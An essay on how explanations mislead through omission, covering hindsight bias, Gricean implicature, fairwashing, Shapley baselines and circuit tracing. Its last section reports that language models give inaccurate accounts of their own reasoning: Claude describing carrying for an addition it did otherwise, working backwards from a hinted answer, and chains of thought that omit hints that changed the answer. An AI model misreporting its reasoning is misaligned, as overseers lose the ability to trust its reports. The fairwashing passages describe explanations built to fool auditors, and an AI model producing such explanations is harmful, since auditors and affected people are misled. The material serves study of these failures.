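The French critic Sainte-Beuve warned that history seen from a distance "produces the illusion that it is rational", because the follies and accidents disappear from view. The novelist John Buchan used this remark in a 1929 lecture, according to the John Buchan Society's *The Causal and the Casual in History*. Historians can't avoid the problem by ignoring what happened later because, as Danto argued, they need that knowledge to write narrative sentences at all.

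Historians risk letting later knowledge into their descriptions of what people knew or intended at the time. "The nobles began the Thirty Years War" is a fair description of what happened in Prague, but "The nobles decided to begin a thirty-year war" is false.

Knowing the outcome also affects which facts seem important. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He told some of them how it had ended, not always truthfully, and asked how likely each possible ending had been. People rated an ending as more likely if he had told them it happened. What he told them also affected which facts in the description they considered relevant, and they were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them.

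A historian who selects only the events that led towards the outcome will make it look inevitable. The quarrels of the 1850s, told one after another, seem to lead straight to the Civil War. But South Carolina had already defied the federal government over tariffs in 1832 and 1833, and both sides prepared to use force before they reached a compromise. A historian who includes this earlier crisis can ask what had changed by 1861. The revisionists would still have to show that the two sides could have compromised over slavery, because the tariff compromise is weak evidence that they could.

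## When a true but partial explanation misleads

A history of the American Civil War's origins can be true in every sentence and still make the war look inevitable by leaving out the tariff crisis of 1832 and 1833. A single true sentence can mislead in the same way, because people who hear one cause named also draw conclusions about the causes left out, and those conclusions can be false.

### What listeners infer from one named cause

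Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, give the example of a student who must pass two tests, anatomy and physiology, to get into medical school. She knows one subject well and the other badly, but her flatmate has forgotten which. When she says "I got into med school because I passed anatomy", the flatmate will probably conclude that anatomy was her weak subject, although she didn't say so. People tend to name the abnormal cause when an outcome required two causes, and a listener who shares this habit can infer that the cause she named was the abnormal one.

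The researchers tested this with the moving balls and the motion detector from earlier studies of abnormality. In the first experiment, 154 participants knew whether the outcome had required both causes or only one. They learned that Ben, an observer who had seen everything, had explained the outcome by naming one of the two causes. They then rated whether that cause was the normal or the abnormal one, from 0 (definitely normal) to 100 (definitely abnormal). The abnormal cause was the ball that was unlikely to get through or the person the boss had told to stay away. The average rating was 84.58 when the outcome required both causes and 41.42 when either was enough.

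The second experiment reversed the task. Its 143 participants knew which cause was abnormal and had to infer from Ben's explanation whether the outcome had required both causes. On a similar scale, where 100 meant that both were definitely required, they averaged 74.07 when Ben named the abnormal cause and 27.25 when he named the normal one.

Kirfel and colleagues compare these answers with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. When participants chose explanations themselves, 87% named the abnormal cause if the outcome required both, and 33% did if either was enough. For a listener who starts with even odds and hears the abnormal cause named,

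P(both required) = 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725,

which is very close to what people answered. For the normal cause the paper gives 0.275, but this seems to be a mistake. The same calculation gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16, so participants were less sure than the rule would have made them.

People also interpreted Ben's explanation according to how they chose causes themselves. Participants who had switched between the abnormal and the normal cause, depending on what the outcome required, drew the strongest conclusions from Ben's choice. Their answers differed by 59 points depending on which cause Ben named, compared with about 31 points for participants who always chose the same kind of cause. A report writer who chooses causes differently from the readers may therefore convey something unintended.

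These conditions made inference easy because participants knew both candidate causes, had only two possibilities to choose between, and had just explained a similar scene themselves. Someone reading about an AI incident may not know the other candidate causes.

### What silence about the credentials suggests

Kirfel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who gave the standard account of how speakers convey more than they say. In a 1975 essay, he proposed that people in conversation expect each other to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, to say only what they believe and have evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear. Listeners assume that the speaker is following these maxims and infer whatever would make that true. If a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job by writing only that his English is excellent and his attendance regular, the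 reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

Suppose the company's report on the lost orders says only, and correctly, that the agent deleted them because the instruction was ambiguous. Readers can infer from the deletion that the agent had access to the live database. But they will tend to assume that this access was no broader than the job required, because they expect a writer who knew otherwise to say so.

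The preference for naming abnormal causes encourages the same conclusion. If the writer named the instruction because it was unusual, the credentials were presumably normal. They were common, since most of the company's runs had them, but that doesn't make them appropriate. In the experiments, people drew equally strong conclusions about rarity and about rule-breaking, and a sentence that names only the instruction doesn't show whether the reader should infer that the credentials were common or that they followed the rules.

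An omission is more misleading in a report that looks careful than in one that looks sloppy, because readers conclude more from silence when they think the writer is thorough. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the access was too broad, and believes that the writer would report this 80% of the time if it were true, and never if it were false. When the report doesn't mention it, the probability falls to 17%. If the reader thinks the writer would report it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%.

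Grice pointed out that speakers can cancel such suggestions. The writer could add that the credentials were broader than the task required or, if nobody has checked, that the investigation did not examine them. Saying that they were not examined matters because readers assume the writer knows the facts.

A true explanation can be worse than none. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* scores an explanation by how much better or worse the listener's choices turn out than they would have without it. In one example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, who also has a thatched roof, asks Alice why. He thinks it equally likely that such fires depend on thatch alone, on drought alone, on both together or on either one. Replacing his roof scores 0, while keeping it scores 1 if thatch plays no part in fires and −1 if it does.

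With no explanation, Bob should replace his roof, because thatch matters in three of the four possibilities and keeping it has an expected score of −0.5. In the original example, the fire required both the drought and the thatch, and Alice helpfully names the thatch. But she could have said only that the house burned down because of the drought. If Bob then assumed that she knew about his roof and would have mentioned thatch if it mattered, he would keep the roof and score −1, which is worse than if she had said nothing.

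### Four conditions for a harmless omission

Since an explanation has to leave out nearly everything, writers need some way to tell which omissions are safe. Four conditions seem reasonable:

- The reader already knows about the factor.
- The factor does not bear on the contrast in the reader's question.
- Knowing about it would not change what the reader should do.
- Knowing about it would not change who answers for the outcome.

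An omission can meet any one of these conditions and still mislead.

People seem to leave out what others can already see. In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025), 284 participants explained events after inferring some of the causes, which they could not observe. They named these unobserved causes more often than existing theories predicted, perhaps because they wanted to pass on what they had worked out. But a reader can know about a factor without knowing that it mattered. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* describes Bob arriving late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before. Charlie is cross, and Bob asks Alice why so that he knows what to apologise for. If only the lateness matters, "because you were late" is a good answer even though Bob already knew that it was a cause, because he can infer that the birthday was not. If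 Charlie is cross about both, the answer is still true, but Bob will apologise only for being late. Similarly, the administrator who set up the agent's credentials knows that they were broad, but may conclude that this did no harm if the report doesn't mention it.

The condition about contrasts fails when somebody has chosen a convenient contrast. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group without a good reason and tells a rejected applicant that she would have received the loan if her income had been twice as high. If this is true, it correctly explains why the bank rejected her and not a richer applicant from her own group. Her group is irrelevant to that comparison, but the bank's favouritism might be her best ground for contesting the decision.

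A factor can greatly affect how people judge a reader even when it doesn't change what she should do. Suppose the engineer has left the company and will never use the agent again, so she doesn't need advice about credentials. If the report names only her instruction, she and her former colleagues may still go on believing that she alone lost the orders.

Conversely, the company may already have accepted full responsibility for the loss and compensated its customers. It employed the engineer and issued the credentials, so it is responsible for the loss whichever the report names. But if the report leaves out the credentials, the company may send its engineers on a writing course and leave the agent's access unchanged.

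Requiring all four conditions would be too strict. A report can safely leave out which fan cooled the company's server, even though hardly anybody knows. It seems better to let writers omit a factor if readers already know both that it was present and that it mattered, or if it has no bearing on the contrast, on what readers should do or on who is accountable for the outcome. Writers can omit the electricity supply because everybody knows about it, and the fan because it is irrelevant to all three. For most readers, neither reason justifies omitting the credentials. Writers also have to apply the rule to every reader they can foresee, including people who read the report years later and know much less than the company's staff do now.

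### Explanations chosen to flatter a model

This rule helps only writers who want their readers to understand what happened, and the bank in the loan example did not want that. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) gave its name to the practice of promoting the false perception that a machine-learning model respects some ethical value. People often explain an opaque model with a short list of rules that gives mostly the same outputs. The paper used census data on incomes and Florida records on reoffending to show that such rules can closely match an unfair model while treating groups much more equally than the model does. An auditor who saw only the rules would think the model fairer than it is.

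Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, measured how such explanations affect people. They asked law students which facts about a defendant should count in bail decisions, then built a model that used race and gender, which the students most wanted to exclude, and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which they thought most relevant. Forty-one students saw either the model itself or one of three explanations, each matching at least 97% of its outputs. The students then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

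| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 9.1% |
| An explanation | yes | yes | 10% |
| An explanation | no | no | 70% |
| An explanation | no | yes | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is very large. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently did not keep them from being misled.

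The explanation that 88% trusted left out a cause and also named jail terms and missed court dates, which the model had ignored, so as a causal explanation it was partly false. It could still match the outputs because other facts about a defendant often correlate with race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation that matches the outputs perfectly can cite features the model ignored. If two features always have the same value and a model uses only one of them, an explanation that cites the other will get every output right. Auditors therefore need to test what the outputs depended on, as well as whether the explanation predicts them.

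The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that fairwashing remains possible even when a model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations (those produced after the output) and does not inspect the model directly. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes designing audits that can withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem.

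Explanations can also create unearned trust when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could not check a language model's answers. Post-hoc explanations and the model's reasoning text made them more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers.

Lakkaraju and Bastani found one promising remedy. They let six other students explore several explanations of the bail model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. Six people are far too few to establish that this works, but it makes sense that readers are harder to mislead when they can choose the contrast themselves.

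### When a long list hides what matters

A company that reports every factor it can find, to avoid misleading omissions, runs other risks. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, which American lawyers take to qualify, and that everyone else would pass. All 83 participants saw profiles of candidates and the model's predictions. One group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy, and another saw those statistics, charts of each candidate's characteristics, and details of similar candidates. All of this was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

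Participants who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also trusted it more than those who saw the least. Of the 28 people who saw the least information, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

This shows that irrelevant detail can make people trust a bad model, but not that a long list hides an important factor that is on it, because every version left out the decisive fact. Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment comes closer to testing the second claim, and its result is more reassuring. When an explanation mentioned race and gender alongside jail terms and missed court dates, only 10% of students trusted the model. But law students will notice race in a bail decision wherever it appears, while few readers would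 notice a permission setting on the fortieth page of an incident report unless they already knew why it mattered.

Grice's maxims explain why long lists can mislead even attentive readers. Speakers are supposed to say no more than the purpose requires, so readers take the mention of a factor as a sign that it matters. Correll and colleagues included all the candidates' characteristics partly because doing so would suggest that the model used them all. Similarly, a report that named the server's fan would make readers wonder what was wrong with the fan.

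The writer can avoid this by leaving out the factors that pass the test for harmless omission and saying what each remaining factor did. *Causation, Meaning, and Communication* (Beller and Gerstenberg, 2025) models how people choose between verbs such as "caused", "enabled" and "affected", and argues that the choice shapes what listeners imagine. "The ambiguous instruction caused the deletion and the credentials enabled it" names both factors, but may well make the credentials sound less important. It would be clearer to write that the same instruction would have done no harm if the credentials had opened only the test copy.

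## How explanation tools choose factors for one model output

Developers also use software to explain what AI systems did, and the software has to leave factors out too. According to Miller, people rarely if ever expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from what may be an infinite number, and cognitive biases influence which ones they pick. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) applied this finding to explanation software. Such software often highlights the features that had the most statistical influence on the output. A feature is one item of a model's input, such as an applicant's income or a word in a review. Mittelstadt and colleagues think the selection should also depend on what the reader wants to know and already expects.

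Even selecting features by weight is not entirely neutral, because there are many ways to measure how much a feature influenced an output, and they can rank the same features differently.

### Dividing the credit among features

Many tools use feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its contribution to one output. One of the leading methods uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in a 1953 paper on games. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes the original problem as how a group of players should divide the cost of a shared service. In the AI version, the features are the players and the model's output is the cost.

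To calculate the score, we start with every feature switched off and switch them on one at a time, recording how much each one changes the output. We do this for every possible order and take the average. For a model with n features, the score of feature i is

s(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S + i) − v(S) ].

The sum covers every set S of features that doesn't include i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only those features are switched on. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

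Suppose a simple model predicts whether one of the coding agent's runs will delete the live database. It has two features, whether the instruction is ambiguous and whether the credentials open the live database. It outputs 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. We want to explain its output for a run in which both were true.

The formula doesn't define "switched off". We could treat the feature as absent, or we could average over the agent's usual runs, in which instructions are ambiguous 10% of the time and the credentials are live 90% of the time, independently of each other.

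| Features switched on | Output if the others are absent | Average output if the others vary as usual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.09 |
| Instruction only | 0 | 0.90 |
| Credentials only | 0 | 0.10 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, whichever feature comes first adds nothing and the other adds 1, so each scores 0.5. In the last column, the instruction adds 0.81 if it comes first and 0.90 if it comes second, so it scores 0.855. The credentials add 0.01 if they come first and 0.10 if they come second, so they score 0.055. Both calculations use the same model, run and formula. They differ only in the baseline, the case or cases that stand in for "switched off", and that change makes the instruction look about fifteen times as important as the credentials.

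More generally, if an output requires two independent features, C and A, the score of C against this kind of background is ½(1 − P(C))(1 + P(A)). This score falls as C becomes more common and is zero if C is always present. A tool that compares an output with typical cases will therefore give more weight to unusual causes, much as people do, and will miss a fault that all the cases share.

The baseline can also be a single case. If it is yesterday's run, which had live credentials but a clear instruction, the instruction scores 1 and the credentials score 0. If it is a run at a company with equally vague instructions but narrow credentials, the scores are reversed. The baseline sets the contrast for the scores, so an analyst who accepts the software's default has chosen a contrast, perhaps without noticing.

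### Choosing a baseline

Mittelstadt and colleagues ask what a feature's contribution is "compared to". A tool can delete a word to find out how much it mattered. But a loan model needs a valid salary, so the tool has to substitute another salary, and it isn't clear which. Choosing a replacement is harder still for images. If the tool replaces parts of a picture with grey, pixels that were already grey seem to have no effect. If it compares the picture with a blurred copy, only fine texture seems to matter, because blurring keeps the colours.

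*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that comparing an input with one whose features are all zero can give strange results, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. A dataset might record women as 0 and men as 1, or the reverse. Comparing with the average person avoids this, but then anyone of average height gets a score of zero for height, however much the model relies on it.

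Sundararajan and Najmi consider the freedom to choose a baseline useful. If a bank has refused someone a loan, the tool can compare her with an imaginary applicant of the same age, so that the explanation names only things she can change. This is Collingwood's principle of naming the causes that someone can control. But this comparison gives age a score of zero even if the model heavily penalises older applicants. A baseline from the applicant's own group would also hide favouritism towards another group.

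People who use Shapley values often defend them with a theorem. It shows that only one method satisfies four reasonable conditions:

- A feature that the model ignores scores zero.
- The scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.
- If a model is the sum of two others, so are its scores.
- Features that play the same role, and have the same values in the case and the baseline, get the same score.

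The theorem doesn't determine which baseline to use, though. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a version with slightly different conditions, in which the result is unique for a given way of switching features off. Sundararajan and Najmi say that the uniqueness result is "meaningless" because there are many ways to do this. That seems too strong, since the theorem still determines how to divide the credit once somebody has chosen a baseline. But the choice of baseline can matter more than the division, as the deletion example shows.

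Some ways of switching features off violate the first condition. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that squares y and ignores x. In nearly all of the data x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but in one very rare case both are 5, and the model outputs 25. A popular version of the method switches a feature on by averaging the model's output over only the cases that share that feature's value. Only the rare case has x equal to 5, so switching x on raises the average from 2.5 to 25. Both features score 11.25, although x has no effect on the output.

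This version measures what we could learn about the output from knowing x, not whether the output depended on x. An auditor might therefore wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature. Replacing features with baseline values avoids this mistake, but it can test the model on combinations that would never occur, such as half a photograph with the rest blacked out. It is still the better method for finding causal factors, provided the analyst checks how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

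### When tools disagree

Different methods can give different scores even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the Shapley value with Integrated Gradients, which moves all the features gradually and together from the baseline to their actual values and adds up their effects on the way. Suppose a cook has five portions of flour and one of eggs, and each cake needs one of each. Starting from an empty kitchen, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit for the single cake to the eggs, because they were the limiting ingredient throughout. The Shapley value gives half to each. (For this example the paper prints 2.5 and −1.5, but its own formula gives 0.5 and 0.5.)

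Mittelstadt and colleagues compare three tools that fit a simple model to a complicated one. LIME gives more weight to cases close to the one it is explaining, DeepLift considers only the closest, and SHAP, which uses Shapley values, averages over all of them. They argue that none of these choices is better in advance. If either of two features would have been enough to produce an output, switching off one at a time changes nothing, so a rule that considers only the closest cases gives both a score of zero. The Shapley value, calculated against a baseline with both features absent, gives each 0.5.

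Scores can also depend on which form of the output the tool explains. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, considered models whose output can be given as a probability, as log odds, or as a decision to accept or reject. Explanations of these three forms could disagree about which feature mattered most, and even about whether a feature raised or lowered the result.

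Small errors in the data can also change the scores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten features, but the model used only three. The version of the Shapley value that averages over matching cases also gave scores to the other seven. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical scores, because no two patients matched exactly any more.

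Some of these disagreements are harmless, because two tools with different baselines measure different things and both results can be correct. But a reader who sees only the scores can't tell whether they differ because of the baselines or because the tools give conflicting accounts of the model.

Many tools display only the highest few scores, so most readers don't see the rest. This can hide a cause whose score is split across several features. Suppose a loan model uses monthly income, yearly income and last year's tax bill, which contain nearly the same information. If each scores 0.2 and age scores 0.3, a tool that displays one feature will show age, although the three income features together score 0.6. Displaying a fixed number of features also doesn't show how much of the total score is left out. The top ten words might account for most of the total in one review and less than half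 in another.

### The nearest change

A counterfactual explanation has no scores. It describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "You would have received the loan if your income had been £10,000 higher." Mittelstadt and colleagues present a method, which Wachter and others proposed in 2018, that finds such a change by minimising

λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x).

Here x is the applicant's actual data, c is a changed version of it, f(c) is the model's output for c, and T is the output she wanted. The function d measures the distance between c and x. The method raises λ, which puts more weight on reaching T, until the output for the nearest c it finds is close enough to T.

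This method tests the model itself on the changed data, whereas LIME relies on an approximation of the model. Which factor it selects depends on how distance is defined. Suppose a model adds an applicant's income to twice her savings, both in thousands of pounds, and approves the loan if the total is at least 60. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 10 has a total of 50, so she would have needed £10,000 more income or £5,000 more savings. If distance is the number of pounds, the nearest change is in her savings. If we instead divide each change by how much that feature typically varies among applicants, say £20,000 for income and £5,000 for savings, the distances are 0.5 for income and 1 for savings, and the explanation will name her income.

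There may also be no single nearest change. If savings typically vary by £10,000, both distances are 0.5. Any mixture that reaches 60, such as £5,000 more income and £2,500 more savings, also has a distance of 0.5. In the database case, if removing any one of the four factors counts as one change, all four changes are equally near, and the software will return whichever it finds first. A better tool would return several near changes that involve different features, so the reader could choose.

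*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that existing methods also ignore how easily people can change a feature. An applicant can apply for credit less often, but she may not be able to raise her income much. Features can affect one another. If she changes jobs to earn more, her time with her current employer will be shorter, which may count against her in the model's output.

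These explanations are also limited to features. The applicant would have got the loan if the bank had required a total of 50 instead of 60. But the search changes only her data, not the bank's rule, so every explanation will suggest that she should have been different.

### Circuits inside a network

Feature attribution and counterfactual explanations leave out what happens between input and output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study this by looking for circuits, small parts of a network that account for a particular behaviour. They commonly judge a circuit by three criteria. It is faithful if it behaves like the whole network when everything else is switched off. It is complete if it contains every part the network uses for the behaviour, and minimal if it contains nothing else.

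A circuit can be faithful without being complete. Suppose two parts of a network can each produce the answer "Paris" without the other. A circuit with only one of them also answers "Paris", so it is faithful. But it is incomplete, because if we switch that part off, the circuit fails while the whole network still answers "Paris" through the other part. Someone who wanted to stop the network from giving this answer would need to know about both parts.

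Recent work suggests that many published circuits are not minimal. *Finding Transformer Circuits With Edge Pruning* found circuits in the language model GPT-2 with fewer than half as many connections as earlier ones. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) examined individual neurons and found that many are irrelevant, even inside components that coarser methods identify as important. So a circuit that is minimal at one level of detail may still contain many unnecessary parts at a finer one.

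The size of a circuit also depends on how much of the output it has to reproduce. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of the network, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the probabilities of the most likely words. A researcher who wants to explain all the probabilities will have to name more of the network.

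### How attribution graphs lose nodes

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trace a single output through a language model by first training a simpler substitute for part of the model. The substitute's units are also called features, but these are patterns inside the model, and many correspond to recognisable concepts such as "say a sport". Their largest substitute for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original for 50% of test prompts. To study one prompt, they correct the remaining errors so that the outputs match exactly, although the two models may still work differently inside.

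The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the output, and each arrow shows how much one node directly contributes to another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph in four steps.

1. Ignore whether each arrow is positive or negative, or drop the negative ones, and scale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1.
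2. Calculate every node's influence on the output by multiplying the arrows along each path and adding up the paths. If A is the table of scaled arrows, the total is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
3. Keep the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the influence.
4. Prune the remaining arrows in the same way, keeping about 98%.

For example, if a feature provides 0.6 of the output's input, and a word provides 0.5 of that feature's input, the word's influence along this path is 0.3. The first step already involves a choice, because dropping negative arrows removes the features that worked against the output.

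With the default settings, a graph typically keeps about a tenth of its nodes and one in 500 of its arrows, while the behaviour it explains falls by only 20%. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary and give figures for one prompt at four settings.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
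| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes. It is different from the completeness criterion for circuits. The replacement score is stricter and counts only the influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the output without involving an error. Before pruning, one of their example graphs scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The best design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored about 0.90 and 0.62. The two papers used different prompts, so their scores are not directly comparable, but in both cases more than a third of the influence lay outside the error-free paths from the prompt to the output.

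Pruning a graph to a set share of influence has different effects from pruning it to a set number of nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the 80% rule to a model that generates images. The median pruned graph had 310 nodes when the target feature was in the part of the model that handles the image and 493 when it was in the part that handles text, even though the text graphs were smaller before pruning. Influence was more evenly spread in the text graphs, so it took more nodes to reach 80%. A limit of 300 nodes would have made the graphs equally long but left out more of the influence in the text graphs.

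Graphs with hundreds of nodes are still too big to read, so people usually make a second selection. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) keeps 95% of the influence and then automatically sorts the features into groups, typically 30 to 50. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts derive the final circuit. Ameisen and colleagues group the features by hand and draw simplified diagrams that often leave out "boring" but necessary parts. For example, the diagram for 36 + 59 omits the features that recognise a maths problem. The researchers deliberately don't measure how much of the output these diagrams explain.

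They suggest that a more principled method might exclude features that are active in all similar prompts. This would work well for someone who wants to know why the model answered 95 rather than another number, but it would also omit from the explanation any fault that affected every addition problem.

The method also misses some causes for technical reasons. Given the words "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG", yet the graph attributes very little influence to the word "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects which earlier words the model attends to, and their graphs do not explain attention. A reader could easily conclude that "National" matters little to the model, when the method may have missed its effect.

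For these reasons they treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for the final digit of 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so its answer depended on those features. Across many pairs of features, the influence in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature. Such tests also have a baseline problem. Ameisen and colleagues cite a study which found that a circuit's faithfulness scores can change a lot with seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers switch off the other parts.

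### Letting people choose the factors

Lai and colleagues tested whether explanations work better when people help choose the factors. They trained a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes. It was right 85.2% of the time. LIME highlighted the ten highest-scoring words in each review. A second, very simple model then predicted which of these words people would consider relevant, and the software greyed out the others.

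The first study had 118 participants. Some wrote down the words they thought relevant in ten sample reviews, some said whether they agreed with the words LIME highlighted, and a control group did neither. All then judged the same 20 reviews with the model's help. The researchers chose these reviews so that the model was wrong about half of them. The selective explanations had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people accepted the model's mistakes. People who had helped choose the words felt they understood the model better and found it more useful, but also found the task more demanding.

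The second study had 161 new participants, who were not asked to choose words. About half saw ordinary explanations, and the rest saw selections based on the earlier group's answers. In each of these groups, about half judged randomly chosen reviews.

| Randomly chosen reviews | Ordinary explanations | Selective explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Model's mistakes that people accepted | 44.4% | 31.5% |

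The other participants judged the 20 reviews from the first study, and again the selection didn't significantly improve their judgements. In the first study, mistakes were concentrated in two of these reviews, so the fixed set may have been unusual. Still, the benefit appeared in only one of the comparisons and needs further testing with other tasks.

The benefit probably arises because people already know which words express an opinion. When the model was wrong, turning irrelevant words grey increased the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. Lai and colleagues doubt that this would work if the people choosing the words knew little about the task. Few people know, for example, which measurements in a blood test should matter.

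Giving people more explanation instead also has risks. In the 2026 user studies by Correll and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues, it made people more likely to accept a bad model or a wrong answer.

### Natural factors and influential ones

Whether a tool should name the factors people find natural depends on what the reader has to judge. Participants in the film study had to judge a review, and a word like "masterpiece" is good evidence about a review whether or not the model relied on it. But someone deciding whether to trust the model needs to see the words that the software turned grey. In one positive review, the model had counted "this" and "to" as signs of a negative opinion. Nobody would naturally choose those words to explain the output, but they show that the model is unreliable.

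Lai and colleagues acknowledge this tension between selectivity and faithfulness, so they kept the irrelevant words visible in grey. They also suggest that engineers looking for errors should see the full explanation with the unexpected features highlighted. An explanation that shows only what readers expect can lead them to trust a bad model, as happened with the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment.

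Influence is the safer starting point because it at least concerns what the model did. A tool should not name a feature that had no influence, however natural it seems. But influence alone is not enough to select the features, since it depends on a baseline and usually produces a longer list than anyone can use. A reasonable procedure is to measure influence against a baseline that suits the reader's question, then select from the influential features according to the reader's purpose. The explanation should state the baseline and the share of total influence the displayed features account for, and mark any influential feature that people would not expect.

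Even a tool that did all this could explain only part of why the database was deleted. It could identify the vague instruction by scoring the words in the agent's prompt, and an attribution graph might show how the instruction led to the command. But the missing confirmation step was a fact about the company's system, and training had shaped the model long before this prompt. To find out whether those factors mattered, an investigator has to look beyond the single output, for example by adding a confirmation step and running the agent again.

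## What models leave out when they explain themselves

Before rerunning the agent, an investigator will probably read the chain of thought it wrote before acting, and may also ask it why it deleted the orders. The chain of thought can be a causal factor, because a model's own earlier words are part of the input for every later word. The agent wrote that this was the test copy, and if it had written the opposite, it might never have sent the command. An explanation that the agent gives afterwards can't have caused the deletion. It adds to the evidence only if the model can still draw on what happened inside it at the time. Otherwise the model has to work out the cause from the transcript, which the investigator can also read.

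### How Claude explained an addition

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which Claude incorrectly explained how it had added two numbers. Claude answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When researchers asked how it had worked this out, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Attribution graphs showed instead that one path through the network estimated roughly how large the sum was while another found its last digit, and together they gave 95.

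Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. Its explanation still works for a child learning addition, since the schoolbook method it describes also gives 95. But it would mislead an engineer trying to predict which sums the model will get wrong, because she would look for forgotten carries.

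Some explanations that models give after answering are internally inconsistent. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, asked a model for 1/7 + 1/17 + 0.54, which is about 0.742. It answered 0.8117. When they asked it to explain, it said that the fractions add up to 0.7117 and that adding 0.54 to this gives 0.8117. Both sums are wrong, but the second matches the answer the model had already given.

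Reasoning written before the answer can have the same fault. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for a cosine it couldn't easily calculate and gave it a hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards, finding intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer. On an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote matched what the researchers found inside the network. Someone who read only the written steps might well have trusted them in both cases.

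### Planting a hint

Researchers can also look for omissions without examining the inside of a model, by adding a cause to the prompt. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They added irrelevant features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct options, to suggest a particular answer. The models shifted towards that answer, but their explanations never mentioned the added features, according to Kunz and Kuhlmann.

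In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a later, four-step version of the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions.

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The third step tests counterfactual dependence, because the model gave a different answer when the hint was absent. The test is good but imperfect, since almost any extra sentence might change an uncertain answer, and the model would sometimes switch to the hinted option by chance.

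Young took the six types of hint from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. In that study, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The acknowledgement rates Young found, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do consistently better.

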